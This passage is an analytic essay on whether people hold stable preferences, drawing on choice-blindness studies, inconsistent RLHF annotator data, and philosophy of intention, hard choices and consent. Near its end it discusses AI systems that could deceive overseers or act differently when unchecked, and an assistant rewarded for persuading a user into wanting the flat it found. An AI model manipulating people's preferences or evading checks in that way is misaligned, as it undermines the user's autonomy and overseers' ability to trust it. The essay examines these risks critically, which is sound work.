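The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed repeated interviews with the same Americans about the same political questions. On several issues, people's answers at different times correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be answering at random (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion to report.

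Unstable answers alone don't establish that many wants do not exist until the question is asked. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and their answers in any two rounds of interviews have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps 30% of them have a fixed view and the other 70% in effect toss a coin each time. Or perhaps everyone has a fixed view but gives the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Both accounts predict that correlation, and both predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer in all of the first three rounds. Their predictions first differ in the fourth round, and only slightly, with 38.8% giving the same answer all four times on the first account and 36.1% on the second.

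The political scientist Christopher Achen made this kind of reply in 1975, arguing that vague survey questions caused most of the instability and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. To settle this from answers alone, researchers would need to ask each person the same question many times without her remembering her earlier answers. If Converse was right, some people would always give the same answer and each of the others would split her answers about evenly, whereas if Achen was right, almost every person's answers would lean one way.

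Other behaviour is more informative. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research by the political scientist John Zaller finding that non-attitudes don't predict what people do or correlate with their related attitudes. A real but badly measured opinion should still have some connection with how a person votes or what else she believes. If Ana's answers about light vary from day to day but she always sits by the window in cafés, she probably does like light, though this doesn't show how long a commute she would accept for it.

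### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters secretly gave people the photograph they had rejected and asked them why they had chosen it. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. When the experimenters reversed people's answers about moral and political attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of the reversals. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

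Wu tried the same trick on an RLHF-style task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people didn't object to any swap.

Although 91% seemed not to notice the swap, their justifications suggest a less extreme conclusion than that figure does. In 42 cases (21%), the reasons fitted the answer they had rejected. One person had picked an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the substitute as specific and accurate, although it included the false claim that Lucifer is a planet. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so they had kept some trace of their first choice. The other 71 justifications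 were too vague to match either answer. Wu sorted the justifications mostly with language models, with some manual checking.

Someone can forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs she preferred and still have had a good reason for preferring it. The website also recorded each choice before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for the labels that developers train on. Testing whether people's choices were stable would have required showing them the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

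Better evidence comes from what people did after a swap. Wu cites experiments in which swapping faces affected people's later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. If Ana falsely remembers choosing the sunny flat, she may become more likely to choose it next time. She may still have had a view beforehand, since she could be treating the false memory as evidence of what she likes, or her existing preference could have changed. But a checker who asked her afterwards would be measuring something the experimenter had helped to produce.

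### When asking changes what people do

Even an honest question can change what people do. In 1993 the marketing researchers Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that households asked whether they intended to buy a car or a computer went on to buy at a higher rate than households that weren't asked. Among people with little intention of buying, repeated questions made a purchase less likely. Both effects were weaker for people who already had experience of the product.

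The question may have created an intention or reminded people of one they already had. The weaker effect on experienced buyers suggests that asking matters most when people's views are least settled. Suppose a checker asks Ana in June whether she plans to move somewhere sunnier, she says yes, and she moves in September. The move would seem to confirm her answer, but the question may have helped cause it.

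### Ratings that developers use to train AI systems

To look for unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings in two datasets of human judgments. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms they score a request's harmfulness from 0 to 100. A pair counted as inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

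Neither figure cleanly measures inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses, and a person may reasonably score different responses differently. An appendix repeats the PRISM count at the same similarity threshold but with 43,933 pairs, and gives a rate of 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the two counts differ so much.

PluriHarms treats four of its seven pairs of prompts as differing in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 pairs of scores labeled "inconsistent" differed in the expected direction, and the appendix classifies these pairs as consistent.

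The cleanest cases are 44 in PRISM where an annotator gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
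| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the response | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that leaders of insurrections can't be good people scored 63 and 85 |

These numbers don't show how common each type is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases in which the scores already disagreed by at least 15 points. They also classified the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting, which helps explain why they classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Someone who scored "Hello" at 10 might instead have been bored or comparing it with a warmer reply she had just seen.

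Ghafouri and colleagues say these problems are common in judgments about values, which matter most for alignment. But only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and they classified none of those four as non-attitudes. Three were constructed preferences and one was the unsettled view. The 44 cases are better evidence that paying people to score greetings wastes money.

In each of the other three pairs in PluriHarms, the two requests are essentially the same but worded differently. Of the 281 pairs of scores for these, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a constructed preference. But the annotator may have firmly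 opposed sabotaging reactors and not recognised the request to maximise power as sabotage. That would be a mistake about reactors, much like Ana's mistake about the painted wall.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in the appendix, they drew five annotators at a time and counted the prompts whose majority verdict differed from the full pool's. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from consistent annotators and for 11 when they drew only from inconsistent ones. The appendix doesn't show how those counts lead to 18.6%.

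This analysis measured inconsistency differently, by how much an annotator's scores vary among different requests on the same theme, relative to the variation in her scores overall. An annotator who distinguishes mild requests from grave ones can therefore look less consistent than one who gives every request on a theme 100. The annotators counted as inconsistent gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, but that may be partly because they made finer distinctions. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects the answer key, but not that the annotators who were removed had no views.

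Wu's third experiment shows what would happen to a reward model if many labels were unstable. Wu reversed a chosen share of the labels in a set of 160,800 human comparisons and trained models on the result. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for a larger one. The usual accuracy test barely revealed the problem, since the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed.

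Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest changed 40% of the small model's preferences, whereas reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart changed 23%. This difference matters for the constructive view because people are probably most likely to make up a preference when two answers are close. But Wu set the error rates, so the experiment doesn't estimate how many labels in real datasets are unstable.

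Developers can't necessarily avoid the problem by using language models as judges. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. The models could normally reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasoning, four were significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also told 13 of the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, and the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

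### Slips, weak preferences and practice

Inattention explains some of these findings, and is the obvious explanation when someone gives 91 points to a chatbot that merely repeated the question. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. Lichtenstein and Slovic have stronger evidence against inattention, because their students still reversed their preferences, almost always in the same direction, when real money was at stake and they were reminded of their earlier answers.

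Another reply is that a preference can be real but weak. If Ana picks the quiet flat over the sunny one 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model turns this into a definite gap in utility. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be defensible when her choices vary because she gives different weight to considerations that matter to her. But a 75% rate can arise in other ways.

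Ana might again choose the quiet flat when she sees a list of rents and the sunny one when she sees photographs. If the assistant sends the list 75% of the time, she picks the quiet flat 75% of the time. If it then starts sending the list only 50% of the time, she picks the quiet flat 50% of the time, though nothing about her has changed.

The rate can also depend on how long she thinks. Suppose three-quarters of the considerations that might occur to her favour the quiet flat. If she goes with the first one that occurs to her, she picks the quiet flat 75% of the time. If she waits for three considerations and goes with the majority, she picks it about 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). Her considerations are the same in both cases and may well be stable facts about her, but they don't determine how strongly she prefers the quiet flat until somebody decides how much thinking counts.

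The economist Charles Plott has argued that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback, and that early inconsistency shows only inexperience. In 1979 he and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit preference reversals as a problem for economics. They accounted for 13 possible objections, including that people behave strangely around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, other researchers later eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

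That is evidence for Plott, but harsh penalties would make people consistent even if they had no preference to discover, since keeping to any ranking avoids the penalty. A better test would give one group practice at choosing between bets and another group practice at setting prices for them. If practice uncovers a ranking people already have, the kind of practice shouldn't affect which bets they end up ranking highest. If practice creates the ranking, the people who practised setting prices might keep favouring long shots. Besides, Ana gets little practice at renting flats. Even if Plott is right about her, she might discover how much she values light only after three more leases, too late for a checker who has to mark the assistant's answer now.

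Many wants are firm, and this evidence is consistent with that. For the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other. The figure was 89% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

Telling which wants are firm is harder, because feeling sure is a poor guide. The students in the first gambling experiment rated the strength of each choice from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.06 if their later prices agreed with the choice and 3.10 if their later prices contradicted it. So an assistant can't rely on Ana saying she is certain.

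Asking the overseer again later in different words would work better, but Ghafouri and colleagues say that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost an extra $250. That would catch the most erratic annotators, though a few repeats can't show whether someone has no view or reports a view badly.

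### A consistent answer to a different question

Someone's answers can also pass every test of consistency without answering the checker's question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking annotators whether a response is helpful. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third possible to act on. They would be answering three different questions, even though each would be reporting a real preference and might give the same scores a month later.

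This can happen with a single overseer too. Suppose the assistant asks Ana to rate each flat out of five after a viewing, but she always rates how pleasant the viewing was. A friendly agent and a warm afternoon earn five stars, and a rude agent earns two. If, a month later, the assistant shows her a video of the same viewing, she gives the same rating. An assistant that learns from these ratings may become very good at finding friendly agents.

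Asking Ana again won't reveal the mistake, because her answers are already stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how different groups respond to the same items, and interviewing annotators about how they understand the instructions. Comparing groups can't help with Ana alone, but the assistant could ask her what the stars mean. If she has been rating viewings all along, she may say so. If she has never thought about what the stars mean, she may make up a definition, and it may not fit the ratings she has already given.

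## The view that saying what you want is a decision and not a report

At the end of a viewing, the letting agent asks Ana whether she wants the flat. She looks at the kitchen again, asks who pays for boiler repairs, and says, "Yes, I'll take it." It would be odd for the agent to ask whether her answer was accurate, because she was still making up her mind until she said yes.

Several philosophers think that asking someone what she wants is often supposed to help produce the answer. When Ana asks herself what she wants, she is usually asking what to go for, and her answer settles something that was open until then. To someone who thinks of wants as facts to measure, this looks like a bad measurement, because the question influenced the answer.

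### The shopper's list and the detective's list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the difference in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything the man puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical. But if the basket doesn't match his list, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Thompson 1998).

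Suppose Ana writes "quiet, under 900 euros, morning sun" before she starts looking for a flat, while the assistant builds a profile of her from her clicks. If the profile predicts that she avoids ground floors and she then rents a ground-floor flat, the profile was wrong. But if the assistant finds her a dark flat, that doesn't make her list wrong, and the assistant should keep looking. Her list sets what the assistant should look for, so a checker is mistaken to treat it as a second profile compiled by somebody with better access to her preferences.

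Anscombe also distinguished expressing an intention from making a prediction. If Ana is stuck on a bus and says "I'm going to be late for the viewing," she is making a prediction, which she would support with evidence about the traffic. If she says "I'm going to take the flat," she is expressing an intention, and she would support it by saying what is good about the flat. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that this distinction depends on another, between evidence and reasons for acting, which Anscombe takes up only later.

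Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, much as they know how some of their limbs are moving. But she also held that one action has many descriptions, and that the person doing it may know it under some and not others. Ana can therefore still be wrong about what she is doing. She knows that she is renting a quiet flat, but not that she is renting a damp one. So this view can also treat the painted wall as a source of error, because Ana didn't decide on a damp flat.

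Ozaltun quotes a similar restriction from the philosopher John McDowell, who says that a person's statement of what she is doing expresses knowledge only if it is true in the ordinary way. If Ana says she is renting a sunny flat and its windows face a wall, she is mistaken, even though she has authority over what she is looking for.

### Answering by looking at the flat

The American philosopher Richard Moran explains where such authority might come from in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If somebody asks Ana whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the clouds rather than examining herself for signs of the belief. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers the question about her belief by answering the question about the weather.

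Moran makes a wider distinction between theoretical and deliberative questions about oneself. Ana could treat "do I want this flat?" as theoretical by seeing in her browsing history how long she spends on top-floor listings and concluding that she wants light. Or she could treat it as deliberative by thinking about dark mornings and heating bills until she decides whether she wants the flat. Moran calls the first kind of answer an attribution and the second an avowal. Ana's sister could make the same attribution from the same history, but only Ana can make the avowal.

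To show what goes wrong without avowal, Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop. As he approaches the tables, he treats his resolution as a fact about his psychology and wonders whether it is strong enough to keep him from gambling. But it can't do that if he only estimates its strength, because it is his resolution only as long as he stands by it. Similarly, if Ana asks whether someone with her record will stick to a limit of 900 euros, she may get an accurate forecast and still not have decided whether to stick to it.

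Critics object that this view works better for beliefs than for desires. If Ana concludes from the clouds that it will rain, she normally believes that it will. But she may conclude that she should take the cheap flat and still long for the expensive one. She learns about that longing much as her sister does, by noticing that she keeps reopening the listing.

Moran accepts that some desires, such as thirst, come over people. His claim is about desires that depend on reasons, such as Ana's wish to live near her job, a wish she would give up if she changed jobs. This restriction is fair, but it means that "what Ana wants" can refer to a longing she discovers or a choice she makes. An assistant could measure the longing, but someone still has to decide whether it should serve the longing or the choice, which is the selection problem again.

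### Wanting something before one can appreciate it

Sometimes a person is trying to acquire a want that she doesn't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to love music that still bores her. The student isn't reporting a present love of the music, and she isn't just predicting a future one, because whether she comes to love it depends partly on her own effort. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that she acts on them while knowing that she only partly grasps what makes the music worth loving.

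Suppose Ana lives on takeaways and tells an assistant helping her find a home that she wants a proper kitchen, because she means to become someone who cooks. An assistant that goes by her past behaviour will drop the kitchen from the search. It may be right that she will never use one, since people often fail to change their habits. But it would be acting on a prediction about her habits when she had told it she was trying to change them.

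Callard thinks the person who has learned to love the music is a better judge of its worth than the beginner. This resembles the idea that Ana's considered view should count for more than her present one. But on Callard's account, the student has to learn to love it through her own work, and nobody else can do that for her by calculating where she would end up.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a harder case, in which an experience can't be known in advance and also changes what a person cares about. Her main example is having a first child. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to pay for a second bedroom because she might have a child. Standard decision theory has her estimate how much she would value life as a parent and multiply that by the probability that she becomes one. According to Paul, Ana can't make the estimate, because she has never been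 a parent and becoming one may change the standards she would judge it by.

Critics reply that Ana can ask other parents. Paul thinks their reports can't replace Ana's own view of a life she can't yet imagine living. Paul suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. The critics seem right that the reports are evidence about how satisfied Ana would be. But if Ana says now that she wants a child, she can't be reporting how much she will value being a parent, so her answer is easier to understand as a decision to find out.

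### When 20 euros off does not settle it

Flat A is cheap and flat B is sunny. Ana knows all she needs to about both and still can't rank them. She seems indifferent. Decision theorists check for indifference with the small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better.

Suppose the landlord takes 20 euros a month off A. Call the cheaper version A+. Ana certainly prefers A+ to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, they would have the same utility, and then

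u(A+) > u(A) = u(B)

so she would prefer A+ to B. But she looks at the new rent and still can't say. So she wasn't indifferent, and no set of utilities can represent her attitude to the three options. Between two identical flats on the same landing, 20 euros off one would have settled it at once.

Ana neither prefers one flat to the other nor is indifferent between them, so her preference is incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experimental studies finding that people have such preferences. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent an incomplete preference, because it would treat an even split between the two flats as equal utility.

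Observing more of her choices wouldn't fix this, because she has to live somewhere and will choose even if she has no preference. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes three explanations for why someone might choose Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The person may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily without a preference, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking further. The record of the choice would look the same in all three cases.

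The small-improvement test doesn't show whether Ana lacks a complete ranking of the flats or has one and doesn't know it. If she has to choose between two sealed envelopes of money and doesn't know which holds more, adding 20 euros to one may not settle her choice either, even though one does hold more. Some philosophers explain hard choices as ignorance of one's own ranking, so they can still hold that what Ana wants is a hidden fact.

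Wang disagrees with them, and uses another of Sartre's examples, a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still be hard. The argument is persuasive about Ana too. If she has lived in both flats and knows both rents, the only thing she could still be ignorant of is exactly how many euros the sunlight is worth to her, assuming that amount is already fixed. It could be, but it is hard to see what would have fixed it.

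A second objection is that incomplete preferences let other people exploit her. Suppose she has been offered A+. The agent suggests swapping it for B, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer either. Then he suggests swapping B for A at the full rent, and she agrees again. She ends up with the flat she started with and pays 20 euros a month more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Thornley and Petersen, that she can avoid this by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up A+, so she refuses A, which she can do without a complete ranking as long as she remembers past offers.

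### Settling the matter by commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks options like these are often "on a par", which means they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equal. The reasons the flats themselves provide don't settle the choice. Chang argues that Ana can commit herself to one of them, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. For example, she could commit herself to being someone who lives in a bright flat and has less to spend.

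Committing herself to light differs from tossing a coin. A coin toss would settle which flat she takes but leave her without a preference, so she would face the same difficulty at the end of the lease. If she has committed herself to light, she now prefers B and has some guidance for next time. According to Wang, Chang thinks that picking arbitrarily between options on a par is never quite appropriate, whereas Wang thinks tossing a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often inappropriate for a choice like the student's.

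Creating a reason just by committing oneself may sound too easy. The usual answer is that a person can do so only where her other reasons leave the matter open, so Ana can't give herself good reason to rent a damp basement by committing to it. An observer would also find it hard to tell whether Ana had made a commitment or discovered a slight preference she already had. The two accounts differ about what would have happened if she had settled on A. If she had a hidden preference for B, choosing A would have been a mistake. On Chang's account, A would have been an equally good answer, and she would have become a slightly different person.

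Someone checking the assistant's work on Tuesday can correctly conclude that Ana prefers neither A nor B, but there is no right answer yet to which of the two she wants. If Ana commits to B on Wednesday, the checker can record that, but it would be unfair to mark Tuesday's recommendation of A as wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. When someone faces a hard choice, it would help her understand the options, leave the decision to her, and not pretend to know which is best. They worry about systems that steer people who have formed no preference towards particular careers because somebody programmed the systems to rank those careers as best. They still think a single scale of reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually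 willing to trade quality against cost.

Wang looks at how a system could detect that a choice is hard. Most systems that pursue several goals either combine them into one score or list every option that isn't beaten on all counts. Neither method picks out hard choices. A single score always ranks the options or gives them a tie. The list would include both of two flats if one had six more hours of sun and cost one euro more a month, although nobody would find that choice difficult.

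Wang suggests giving the system several sets of weights and having it report a preference only when they all agree, though the paper doesn't test this. Suppose A saves Ana 200 euros a month, B has three more hours of sun a day, and she could reasonably value each of those hours at 50, 70 or 90 euros a month. The extra sun is then worth 150, 210 or 270 euros. The first set of weights favours A and the other two favour B, so the choice is hard. It stays hard after the 20-euro discount raises A's saving to 220 euros, because the third set still favours B. If A saved her 280 euros, all three would favour A.

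This reproduces the small-improvement test. But somebody has to choose the range of weights. If 95 euros an hour were also reasonable, the sun could be worth 285 euros, and a saving of 280 would no longer settle the matter. Wang also argues that current systems couldn't resolve a hard choice as people do, because they can't revise their own goals as people can. Even if a system could, Ana would still have to decide what she wanted, because the system would only be settling its own goals.

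### Predicting what a committee would say

In December 2024 Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post about research on combining human and AI judgments that Jain and colleagues later reported in full. They wrote that people would probably have to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values, partly because those values change. They also claimed that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI about human values, and the later paper repeats this claim.

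Charlie Steiner, who argues elsewhere that people have no single true set of values, objected in a comment. People give different answers in different contexts, so somebody has to interpret those answers before acting on them. People may also reject their own earlier answer when asked about it, and perhaps prefer the result of some non-human process, which would be a paradox if their answers were always accurate. He added that AI systems will eventually be good enough to predict how people behave in new situations, so no safety plan should depend on their being unable to.

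Bridgers and colleagues replied that they had meant that a human value has to be one that humans actually hold. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action isn't in line with human values. They hadn't meant to deny that people can describe their values badly when they are hurried, badly informed or poorly motivated. They accepted that "accuracy" might be a misleading word and suggested saying instead that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. As an example, they imagined people answering and debating a series of questions, and an AI using the answers and debate to draft a constitution for itself. The people criticise the draft, the AI points out where their criticisms seem inconsistent, and the people reconsider. However capable AI becomes, people would have to decide whether the result was reasonable.

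Steiner agreed that humans are the source, but he thought trying to make them more accurate was doomed. People aren't very consistent even in neutral settings, their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read, and some may regard snap judgments as an important part of being human. He wanted AI systems to learn an account of human values that holds up despite this inconsistency. He described a committee reviewing the constitution as "a physical system that can be predicted". If an AI could accurately predict what the committee would say about a proposal, it could treat the prediction as feedback, and the committee wouldn't need to meet. He thought this might even be safer, because an AI has more opportunity to manipulate a real committee.

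In their last reply, Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They argued that people would have to keep checking, because values change and systems can drift. A system that could predict people perfectly might also deceive them, or behave differently once it was in use. They accepted that human input could be more limited if an evaluation found the system accurate, but they were reluctant to assume that the AI knows best and ignore people who disagree.

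Their question about verification is serious. If a real committee meets 300 times and the AI predicts every verdict correctly, we can be 95% confident by standard statistics that its error rate is below about 1%, but only for proposals like the ones in the test, and only if the AI behaves the same way when nobody is checking. The proposals that matter most may be unlike anything the committee has seen. Steiner's point about reading lists also applies to the committee he wants to predict, because somebody has to choose what its imaginary members have read, and a prediction can be perfectly accurate about a badly chosen committee.

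But this defence of human involvement weakens as prediction improves. If the only reason for holding the meeting is to find out what the committee thinks, a prediction everybody has good reason to trust would make the meeting unnecessary. Bridgers and colleagues nearly grant this. To resist it, they would need to say that the committee does something by deciding that nobody can do by predicting its decision.

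### Consent

Consent is a good test of whether a decision does something a prediction can't. Suppose a hospital has a computer that always correctly predicts which operations people would agree to. A patient is in the waiting room, awake and able to talk. The computer predicts that she would consent to surgery, so the surgeon gives her an anaesthetic without asking. The surgeon has all the information her answer would have provided, but he still wrongs her, because she hasn't given him permission.

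If she were unconscious and needed the operation urgently, most people would think he should act on the best available prediction of what she would say. So predictions matter to consent, but mainly as a substitute when the person can't decide for herself. The prediction may be equally accurate whether or not she is conscious, but he can ask her only if she is.

The same holds for the lease. If the assistant signs in Ana's name because it is certain that she would have signed, she hasn't agreed to anything, and she could reasonably refuse to pay. Suppose instead that she has told it to take any quiet flat under 900 euros, and it signs for one that it thinks she has only a 70% chance of liking. She is probably bound, because she gave it the authority to choose. So a guess she authorized can bind her even if it is less accurate than a prediction she didn't authorize. The chain of delegates in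 *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises the same question, because the AI would act on predictions of handovers that nobody had made.

Someone on Steiner's side could answer that Ana just has another preference, to be asked. A good enough predictor would know this and ask her before signing a lease, but not before discarding a listing with no bathroom. This would often lead to the right behaviour, but it makes the surgeon's duty to ask depend on whether the patient minds not being asked. If the computer also predicted that she wouldn't mind, he would be free to go ahead, and that seems wrong, because she could have waived her right to be asked but didn't.

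The argument from consent concerns who may settle a matter, so it doesn't establish that Ana has no preference until she speaks. It also gives no reason to consult her about everything, since nobody needs permission to make a shortlist. But it does give the checker a reason to ask whether the assistant left Ana the decisions that were hers, as well as whether it guessed well. To answer the first question, he needs to know which decisions were hers and what she authorised, and he can often find this out without knowing how she weighs sun against rent.

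### People who are wrong about their own motives

This view gives a lot of weight to what people decide on the basis of their reasons, but there is evidence that they often don't know what moved them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Of the shoppers, 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices largely by working out what would be a plausible reason, much as an observer would. The experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made, also suggest this.

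If Ana says she wants the flat because it is quiet, she may therefore be wrong about why she wants it. Perhaps she wants it because it was last on the list. Moran's defenders can reply that his claim was never about causes. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose the fourth pair isn't wrong about having chosen it, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a good deal about what they are thinking, as opposed to how they came to think it. Giving quiet as her reason also commits Ana to giving up the flat or finding another reason for wanting it if the street turns out to be noisy.

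That is a good reply when the options differ in quality. It is less reassuring about hard choices, where the merits don't settle the matter, as with the stockings. If A and B are on a par, the order of the list may decide what Ana experiences as a commitment. The assistant could tell her that the order probably influenced her, reverse it, and ask again. If she still wants B and keeps planning her life around it, she has made the commitment her own, even if B's position on the list started it. If she switches to whichever flat is now last, she had only picked a flat and not committed to it.

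A 1993 experiment by Wilson and his colleagues poses a bigger problem for anyone who recommends deliberation. They let students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to think beforehand about why they liked or disliked each one. Those students tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. It may matter that they were thinking about their reactions to the posters, which Moran would call a theoretical question about oneself, whereas his deliberator thinks about the posters. But the two are hard to separate in practice, and Ana could easily talk herself into a flat because its advantages are simple to put into words.

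## What happens to the check when the AI can change what the person wants

If thinking about posters for a few minutes can change which one a student takes home, a skilled persuader can probably change which flat Ana wants. An assistant with that skill could make the report "she wants B" true either by finding a flat she already wants or by getting her to want the flat it has found.

Changing what Ana wants is different from deceiving her. If the assistant says flat A is dry when the walls are damp, someone with a damp meter can show that it was wrong. But suppose it spends an evening talking up flat B until Ana really wants B, and then reports that she wants B. The report is true, Ana will confirm it, and her clicks will fit it. Persuaders often lie, and a checker can catch the lies, but an assistant might do all this using only true statements.

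### Persuasion and a weekend away

Suppose Ana values A at 10 and B at 6. After an evening of persuasion, she would value A at 4 and B at 14.

If the assistant goes by the score that Ana gives her flat at the end, leaving her alone and renting A earns 10, while persuading her and renting B earns 14, so it persuades her. If it goes by the scores she gives today, A gets 10 and B gets 6, so persuading her gains nothing.

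The 14 and the 10 come from two different states of mind, and it isn't obvious that they are on the same scale. If persuasion left Ana less enthusiastic about everything, with A at 2 and B at 7, she would still rank the flats as in the first case. But renting B would score only 7, compared with 10 without persuasion, so the assistant would leave her alone. The assistant's reason to persuade her therefore depends on the scale, even though Ana before and after persuasion would disagree about which flat is better in either case.

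Now suppose nobody persuades Ana. Instead, she spends a weekend in B's neighbourhood, finds a swimming pool and a good bakery, notices how quiet the square is at night, and comes home valuing A at 4 and B at 14. Most people would say that she has learned something and that it would be silly to hold her to Friday's scores. But her scores have changed exactly as they did when she was persuaded, so an assistant that goes by her later scores has as much reason to arrange the persuasion as the weekend, and one that goes by her earlier scores has no reason to arrange either.

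Each of the five views has to account for this pair of cases. Someone who thinks a want is a fact about the mind can say that there was one fact on Friday and another on Monday, and that the assistant could have measured both correctly. He then has to say which day counts. He might add that the weekend changed only Ana's beliefs about B, not the weights she gives to quiet and swimming. This helps if persuasion works by changing the weights. But the assistant could have changed her beliefs by telling her about the pool, and the weekend may have taught her to care about swimming.

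Someone who appeals to reflection must also decide what kind of influence an evening with the assistant is. Someone who thinks the facts leave the answer open needs a premise about which choices are mistakes and another about which changes are improvements. On the constructive view, Ana may have had no settled opinion of B on Friday. If so, the assistant had no opinion to overwrite, and the complaint against persuasion has to be about how she formed her preference. If saying what she wants is a decision, Ana still made one after being persuaded, and the question is what sort of influence stops it from being hers. Contract law has a rough answer for people, since fraud and threats can undo an agreement but a good sales pitch usually can't.

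### When the reward function is part of what changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. They replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state and includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The rule for what happens next then covers the person too:

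T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

When the world is in state s and the person is in state θ, the AI's action a can change both states. This model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

In this model, any version of the person can score any step, including steps that version didn't live through. Somebody therefore has to choose which version's scores to add up. The choice doesn't matter if one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no such plan exists, as in Ana's case.

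The choice remains even if we treat Ana's state of mind as one more feature of the world and write a single reward function that depends on it, because that function still has to score each moment somehow. The obvious way is to use Ana's view at that moment, which is already one of the possible choices and has its own faults.

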